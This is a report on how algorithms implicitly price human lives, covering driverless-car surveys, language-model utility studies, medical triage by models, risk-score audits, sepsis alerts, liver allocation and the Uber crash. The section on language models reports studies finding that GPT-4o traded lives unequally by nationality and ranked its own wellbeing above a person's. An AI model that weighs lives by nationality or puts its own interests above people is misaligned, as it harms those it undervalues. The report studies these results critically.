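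In this case, equal weights make the car pass the cyclist with the smallest gap available, so an engineer who chose them to stay neutral would have favored the driver. Suryana and colleagues don't recommend any particular weights.

### Asking people where the car should drive

If society is to choose the weights, somebody has to find out what people want. The most famous attempt is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors chose between two outcomes of a fatal driverless-car accident, such as hitting a group of pedestrians or crashing and killing the passengers. The survey collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. A carmaker that acted on the preference for the young would break the German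 commission's rule on age.

The usual objection is that real cars hardly ever face such a choice. In the survey, a crash is certain and participants know exactly who will die, whereas a real planner deals with small probabilities of a crash and can normally brake. An engineer therefore learns almost nothing from the survey about how much room to leave a cyclist.

Defenders answer that small risks add up. A car that drives slightly closer to the cyclist than to the lorry on its other side makes no life-and-death choice on any one trip, but over many millions of trips it partly determines who dies. This is a good reason to ask people how they would divide the risk, but the survey's answers may not carry over, because people may choose differently when nobody is certain to die.

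Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with ordinary traffic. They showed German participants a driverless car between two other road users and let them move it left or right in 99 steps. A crash was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a crash was lowest in the middle and rose as the car moved towards either side. The researchers varied how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one road user was a cyclist, and whether participants were to imagine riding in the driverless car.

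On average, participants moved away from the fuller car, even though this made a crash more likely. In the study's regression, going from one person on each side to five against one moved the participant's car by about 9 of the 99 steps. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, although the instructions described every crash as equally deadly.

The results were very similar when participants imagined themselves as passengers. This is surprising because people in earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes wanted to ride in cars that protected them at all costs. Here they accepted a higher chance of their own death to make a worse accident less likely. They apparently understood this trade-off, since 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly identified the middle as the safest position for the passenger.

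A passenger who cared only about the number of deaths would have moved less than an outside observer. With the participant on board, hitting the car with five people kills six and hitting the other kills two, so the ratio is three to one instead of five to one. The measured effect was slightly smaller for passengers, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

The choices were hypothetical, as in the surveys behind some VSL estimates, and it's easy to be generous when a choice has no real consequences. Krügel and Uhl also kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants who answered two comprehension questions correctly, so the final group may represent the German public less well than the original sample did. More importantly for a life-cost parameter, moving the car sideways took no extra time, so the answers give some idea of how people would divide a risk but not of how long they would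 wait behind a cyclist to reduce it.

### Exchange rates in language models

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o has no weight labelled "collision" or "delay", so in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer its values from many forced choices. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour one letter.

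They then assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², the chance that the model picks x is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the answers. To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people saved, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

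U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

GPT-4o assigned equal utility to saving about 10 people in the United States and saving one in Japan. It also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. In a separate comparison, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These rates are very sensitive to small changes in utility. If the curves for two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. When the exponent is 2.3, the rate is 10 to 1. If different wording halves the exponent, the rate drops to about 3 to 1.

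Mazeika and colleagues had reason to think they were measuring more than noise. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes of many kinds, and the largest models gave circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest inferred utility more than 60% of the time.

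But preferences that a model shows consistently in one kind of question may not appear in another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale, and it chose the "No preference" option for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

The wording also affects the rates. The original options state who is saved but not what happens to the people in the other option. When a critic reran the published code with each option listing both who would be saved and who would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The order of the countries stayed the same, so the model probably tends somewhat to favour certain nationalities when it has to pick. Mazeika has also reported that letting a model reason before it answers brings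 the rates much closer to one.

So "10 American lives for one Japanese life" describes how GPT-4o answers one kind of question when it can't call the options equal, and is a poor description of what it would do with a scarce ambulance. Those answers could still matter if a developer built a system that forced such choices, though a sensible developer would let the system choose at random.

The same method has continued to produce uneven rates in newer models. In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium found in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, treated people roughly equally across race and sex. These results are open to the same objections because the method is similar. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used different trade-offs, designed around an AI system's situation, and found that coherent preferences were rare.

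None of these results gives a usable monetary value for a life. The nationality experiment included cash sums among its options, but the models ranked nearly all the sums below saving anyone.

### Models that allocate care

Medical scenarios are closer to how somebody might actually use a model. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, lung cancer treatment or hip operation. Only one has a history of smoking, drinking, drug use or poor diet that may have contributed to the illness. The model can give the treatment to either patient or leave the choice to chance.

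In the kidney scenarios, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as the 4.42 given by people in an earlier study. Most of those people gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate it at random. Extended reasoning, if anything, made that choice more common. Khan and colleagues also found that models took a neutral option when they had one. Because the scarce resource was a single treatment rather than a budget, the answers don't show how much a model would spend to save someone.

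*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a life-cost parameter. It used written cases in which a model decides whether to send a patient to an emergency department. Sending too many patients wastes money and staff time, and sending too few means some die at home. The six models, each tested at three levels of reasoning, were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash.

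The experiment separates what a model predicts from how it acts on the prediction. The researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate conversation asked it for a recommendation. They then looked for the probability above which the model tended to refer patients, and converted it into a ratio of how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. A model that refers patients above a probability of 1 in 11 is acting as though a missed emergency were ten times worse. The same calculation turns Kaiser's 8% threshold into a ratio of 11.5 to 1.

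When the prompt did not mention costs, the ratios ranged from a moderate preference for safety to a strong one, depending on the model and the reasoning level. A hospital that switched models or raised the reasoning level could therefore change its threshold without anyone deciding to.

The researchers next added a sentence to the prompt stating how much worse one error was than the other, which had previously been left implicit. The ratios ranged from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction closely even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted unless they could reason first.

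The break-even rule can convert these ratios into dollar amounts. Suppose that every emergency visit costs $1,500 and that sending a patient with a true emergency to hospital at once lowers the chance of death by 5 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the calculation ignores any benefit other than survival.

| Missed emergency to unnecessary referral | Refer above a probability of | Implied price per death averted |
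|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | $60,000 |
| 5:1 | 17% | $180,000 |
| 10:1 | 9% | $330,000 |
| 100:1 | 1% | $3 million |

To match the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, the ratio would have to be about 470 to 1, and the model would have to refer anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of an emergency. On these figures, a ratio of ten to one puts a rather low price on a life, even though it sounds very cautious.

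As with any alert threshold, these prices also depend on calibration, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose the threshold by testing the model on cases its own doctors have reviewed. This can correct for poor calibration as long as the model still ranks patients well, which these models did.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, prompted the study. Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that it recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 and the models that Yamin and colleagues highlight from other families recognised 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The 64 emergencies in this comparison seem to be only four medical cases in 16 versions each, with changes to details such as the patient's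 race and sex. One badly handled case could therefore change the share of emergencies recognised by 25 percentage points.

ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the product's poor record could therefore have come from how it weighed the two errors, and a sentence in its instructions might have fixed that part.

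But the researchers could not run this test on ChatGPT Health, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact settings. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so no single cost ratio fully explains its results. Experiments like this one can isolate a weight's effect on patients or cyclists, but they can't show which weight a company has put in its product.

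## Audits of clinical scores against patient records

Hospitals keep patients' risk scores alongside records of what happened to the patients afterwards. Researchers with access to both can test a product already in use, even without its source code. The best-known audit of this kind found a fault in what the algorithm was trained to predict.

### A score for need that predicted spending

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with several serious illnesses. Specially trained nurses coordinate their care, and family doctors keep more appointments free for them. This help is expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used scores. The industry estimates that tools of this type are used on about 200 million Americans a year.

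The study used a large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

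Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Tests also showed that they had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia. Judging by earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in the death rate.

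To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The break-even rule converts this gap into a difference in price. Suppose that a place in the programme costs the same for everyone and that its benefit is proportional to the number of illnesses a patient has. A Black patient at the cut-off would then gain 4.8 / 3.8 = 1.26 times as much as a White patient from the same spending. The hospital was therefore implicitly willing to pay about 21% less for the same improvement in a Black patient's health.

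### Why ordinary checks missed it

The developers left race out of the software's inputs and trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Someone checking it for racial bias would probably have looked at those inputs first and then tested whether the predictions were equally accurate for Black and White patients, which they were. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

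Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, although they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance, many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Whichever of these reasons apply, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, so making its predictions more accurate won't fix the problem.

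The industry's benchmarks had the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have dropped in that ranking.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the training target. The table shows who scored in the top 3% and how much of the hospital's total cost and illness that group accounted for.

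| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the algorithm to predict illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group and identified more illness overall, but the algorithm then predicted spending less accurately. There seems to be little reason for that to matter in a programme for sick patients, though it might matter for financial planning.

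The 26.7% is a more realistic target than the 46.5% from the simulation. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which real software has to predict, and it replaced White patients with Black patients but never the reverse. The 46.5% measures how unequal the two groups' health was at the cut-off, and no hospital could reach it just by buying a better model.

Doctors did very little to correct the software's under-selection of Black patients, perhaps because they started from its shortlist. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had ignored race and picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

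Even somebody who cared only about money should have preferred avoidable costs as the target, which would have raised the Black share by half, because the evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations. They increase spending on primary care and help at home, and don't seem to reduce costs overall. There is still a case for predicting costs, since health systems run the programmes partly to save money and the patients who will cost most may offer the largest savings. Spending is also easier to measure than health, which can mean many things.

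### What happened after the audit

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients. It also found that Black patients had more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new training target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

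This is a much better replication than most audits get, since the company had the data to refute the finding and a strong incentive to do so. The fix is less certain, because in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on an improved version for a future release, and a reduction in a test does not show what customers later installed.

The article did not name the company, but press reports soon identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth asking it either to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment.

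It is hard to know how many health systems still choose patients with a score trained on costs. There is no public list of the scores they use, and it is easier for them to replace a biased score quietly than to announce that it was biased. The mistake was to use predicted costs as a measure of which patients needed a nurse. Cost prediction is sensible for some other purposes. Medicare, for example, adjusts its payments to private insurers with a model of patients' expected spending, because spending is what it needs to know.

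### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can prevent deaths. Epic Systems sells the electronic records system that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it added a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which reports a later test in two Houston emergency departments, says the earlier results showed that the model caught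 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

The Michigan team also measured how often the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. The model did it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's own fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

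Much of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which hospitals assign for payment. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that billing codes are an imprecise definition and "not the one that is clinically meaningful". The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so some of the model's successes were probably cases the doctor had spotted first. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not been given antibiotics in time.

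Results also varied between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals that would benefit most from a good warning.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new model that uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes and can be adjusted to each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems. The new model ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and outperformed the old version at every site. When both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by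 the new one had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

Each health system chooses its own threshold, and the same threshold can catch very different shares of cases. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Epic suggests starting at 25, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. At Emory it would catch more than 60%, but would also produce more false alarms than a threshold of 37.

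Even 60% is a high estimate. The new model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before it could give one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the auditor counts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston without showing doctors its scores. They used the standard model, without local adjustment, and Epic's suggested threshold of 25. Counting each hospital stay once, the model caught 62% of cases and flagged about six patients without sepsis for each one with it. When they instead checked the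 score every hour and counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within the next eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Counting by hospital stay makes the model look better because the test treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For those with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, so an early false alarm can block a later true one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model ranked patients correctly only 53% of the time.

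### What a sepsis threshold costs

Suppose that checking a patient after an alert costs $50 of staff time and that an alert lowers a septic patient's chance of death by 2 percentage points. Both figures are invented. The table shows the average cost of averting a death under different ways of counting, calculated with the break-even formula from the start of the report.

| Test and method of counting | Checks per true case | Cost per death averted |
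|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, all cases caught | 8 | $21,000 |
| First version, Michigan, only cases without timely antibiotics | 38 | $95,000 |
| Second version, Boston area, each stay counted once | 7 | $17,000 |
| Second version, Boston area, hourly count | 25 | $63,000 |
| Second version, four health systems, sepsis within 12 hours | 21 to 35 | $53,000 to $88,000 |

As with Kaiser's alerts, the threshold itself probably implies a higher price per death averted than these averages. In the Boston test, the model flagged about 4,500 stays and caught 650 cases. Suppose a lower threshold would catch another 100 cases but require 3,000 more checks. The change would avert two deaths for $150,000, or $75,000 each. A hospital that refuses it is acting as if averting a death were worth less than $75,000, compared with the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses.

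Most hospital managers would reasonably reject that description, because staff who get too many false alarms start ignoring alerts, including true ones. If the lower cut-off led staff to ignore one alert in ten, they would act on 675 true cases instead of 650. The hospital would then spend $150,000 to avert half a death, or $300,000 per death averted. If staff ignored more than about 13% of alerts, the lower cut-off would lead to more deaths than the higher one, even though the higher one looks stingy.

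The 2 percentage points are the weakest part of the calculation. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version reduces deaths, and the Boston test could not measure it because staff never saw the alerts. Hundreds of hospitals are therefore choosing a threshold without knowing how much an alert helps. They also have few independent tests to consult. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, included 22 independent tests of Epic's predictive tools published between 2018 and August 2025, according to TechTarget.

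### The liver Transplant Benefit Score

The score that Britain uses to allocate donated livers trades one patient's life against another's rather than against money, because the scarce good is organs. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, had 781 people on its liver list at the end of March 2025, and moving one of them up moves somebody else down. But the score's main fault closely resembles the one that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

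The National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018. When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the patients waiting, using 28 facts about the donor and the patient. In simplified form,

score = expected years alive in the next five with this liver − expected years alive in the next five without a transplant

The hospital treating the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the working group that recommended this approach in 2014 defined benefit as the whole difference in expected survival. The developers counted only the first five years because they had good data for that period but not for longer ones.

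The following invented example shows what the limit does.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life without a transplant | 6 | 2 |
| Expected years of life with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Full gain | 29 | 12 |
| Years alive in the next five without a transplant | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Years alive in the next five with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Score | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The younger patient would gain 17 more years than the older one, but the older patient gets the liver because the score ignores any year of life after the fifth. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most recipients live through nearly all of those five years, so the predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for almost everyone. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would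 die without a transplant, although the planners chose it over the old system because it was supposed to consider the benefit of a transplant as well.

### How the age effect came out

A patient group had warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In its response to the official consultation, it wrote that a five-year cap would underestimate the gain for younger patients and that the model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. The developers kept the cap. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers' 2024 article on the scheme listed the cap as a limitation but did not mention its effect on the young.

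*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reported that the UK's liver allocation software produced results that made no medical sense. The software predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. As a result, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score for about the first three years. The developers had built separate models for the two groups from different sources of data, so the problem was not visible in either model alone. NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the estimates in October 2022.

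The press reported the age effect in 2023. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, before the scheme patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60, and the gap had since grown to 156 days. In November the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she asked the health service to explain the score and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. Doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

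She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had worked with Attia on the cancer fault. She could see how the score treated younger people by entering different ages, which required neither the source code nor a statistics degree.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Early evidence supports the claim that the system was saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen.

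There is also a decent argument for helping the older patient in the example first. Without this liver, the 60-year-old will probably die soon, whereas the 30-year-old may live long enough to get another one, in which case both survive. If a score counted only lifetime gains, older patients could die while younger ones who could have waited years received livers first.

That argument works only if the score identifies urgent cases, and a 2024 study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* suggests that it often doesn't. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes the main result. The software predicted more benefit for older patients, including some not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. If so, age was raising the score even when urgency was not, and the argument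 fails for those patients.

### The scheme now

The longer-term results are less impressive than those from the first two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Before it, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The share within two years of joining was 12% to 14% before the change and 9% to 14% after it. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score.

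The same review mentions a software error from September 2019, when an update for kidneys and pancreases accidentally changed which liver patients the software listed for offers. Removing the change took eight days.

The score also counts only survival, so a year of constant pain is worth as much as a year of good health, unlike in a QALY. This avoids the disability objection, but it means that relieving misery adds nothing to the score. People whose liver disease causes terrible symptoms, such as itching that makes sleep almost impossible, but no immediate risk of death may go on a separate list. The software sends about 10% of the livers to that list at random. This percentage is also a parameter, and it largely determines how long those patients wait.

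In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme. *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft report from PSC Support, a charity for people with one type of liver disease, describes the main recommendations. The score should stop using age without an adjustment, and it should consider quality of life as well as the risk of death. Patients should be able to appeal, and everyone should have access to a tool for calculating scores. The charity welcomed these changes but noted that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

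The Transplant Benefit Score was still in use in October 2025. In November, statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

If the score counted ten years of survival instead of five, younger patients would benefit, but some older patients who now get a liver would die waiting for one. Statisticians can estimate how many, but that estimate doesn't settle how many years of a young person's life should outweigh an older person's last chance. Patients and the public have at least as good a claim to decide that as the people who built the score from five years of data.

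### Access, outcomes and private thresholds

Obermeyer and colleagues had much better access than most outsiders get. The hospital's data included the score's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. The researchers had not signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer and did not contact it until they had their findings. Privacy law kept them from publishing the records, so they released an artificial dataset with similar properties for others to check.

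Tests of Epic's model depend on hospitals that are also Epic's customers. Epic itself checked the second version at three sites, and Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the results. A hospital can learn more by running a model silently before launch, as in the Boston test. Once staff see the alerts, they may order more tests and antibiotics in response. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model can seem to have predicted a case that met the definition partly because of its alert.

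An auditor also needs to check a score against an outcome other than the one it was trained to predict. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was fair when measured against costs, and they found the fault only when they looked at illness. The liver score might also look fine if it were measured only against five-year survival.

Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity in how well the second version of Epic's sepsis model worked. But their definition of sepsis, like the one Epic used to develop the model, counts only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in some group, those cases are missing from both the training data and the test. There is no evidence that this is happening, but this test could not have detected it. Researchers could look for unexplained deaths among patients with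 no sepsis diagnosis, or have doctors review a random sample of charts.

Patient records contain very little about why anyone chose a parameter. The hospital data in the Obermeyer study could not show whether the developers had considered predicting illness and rejected it, or simply used the easiest number to get. More is known about the liver score because the patients' warning survives in the papers of a public consultation, which a private company has no duty to hold.

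Thresholds are often just as hard to find. Obermeyer and colleagues knew the 97th-percentile threshold because the hospital told them, and another customer of the same company could have used the 90th or the 99th. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases, which makes the sites comparable but gives little information about what their nurses see. To learn why a hospital chose its threshold, and how much nursing time it was willing to spend to avoid each missed case, an outsider would need the minutes of the meeting where staff decided, which hospitals rarely publish.

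## What crash investigations found in driving software

After a fatal crash, federal investigators can sometimes get the software's exact settings and the company's reasons for choosing them, which auditors of hospital scores usually lack. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's driverless-car division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the limits Uber had put on the car's braking.

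### The one-second delay

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It did the same if the braking would have to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a limit on jerk. In an emergency it followed these steps:

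1. It held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a crash, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a crash, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

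Uber told investigators that it delayed the software's braking because it was worried about false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software was still in development, and without the delay it might have braked violently for hazards that weren't there.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
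| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classes her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It classes her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around it, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
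| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving across the road. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them and Uber trained the operators to expect them.

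### How much the braking limits mattered

When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The next table gives rough estimates of how fast it would have hit her under different rules, assuming that the brakes responded instantly and that she was still in the way.

| Change to the software | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Remove the delay only | Slightly under 39 mph |
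| Allow hard braking to soften a crash, but keep the delay | 38 to 39 mph |
| Make both changes | 30 to 35 mph |
| Make both changes and raise the jerk limit to 20 | 21 to 23 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved very little, because the software would have immediately determined that it couldn't prevent the crash within its limits and would have slowed gently. Allowing hard braking but keeping the delay would have left only 0.2 seconds to brake. Even with both changes, a jerk limit of 5 meant that the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, which was longer than it had. An auditor who tested these settings one at a time could easily conclude that none of them was dangerous.

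In *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, a 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death rises from 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph to 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming its own sensors worked perfectly. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph.

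### The price of a smoother ride

The delay is an implicit life-cost parameter, because Uber accepted a higher risk in real emergencies in return for fewer needless hard stops. Some invented figures show what price it might imply. Suppose that without the delay the car would brake hard for a false alarm once every 1,000 miles, and that each false alarm costs $5 in discomfort and disruption. Over 10 million miles the delay then saves $50,000. Suppose the same distance also includes one real emergency, in which the delay and the other limits together raise the chance of a death by 30 percentage points. The implied price is

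$50,000 / 0.3 = about $167,000 per death averted

This assumes that nobody takes over from the software. If the operator prevents 95% of the extra deaths, the price rises twentyfold, to about $3.3 million. The same code can therefore imply very different prices, depending on how well the operator is paying attention.

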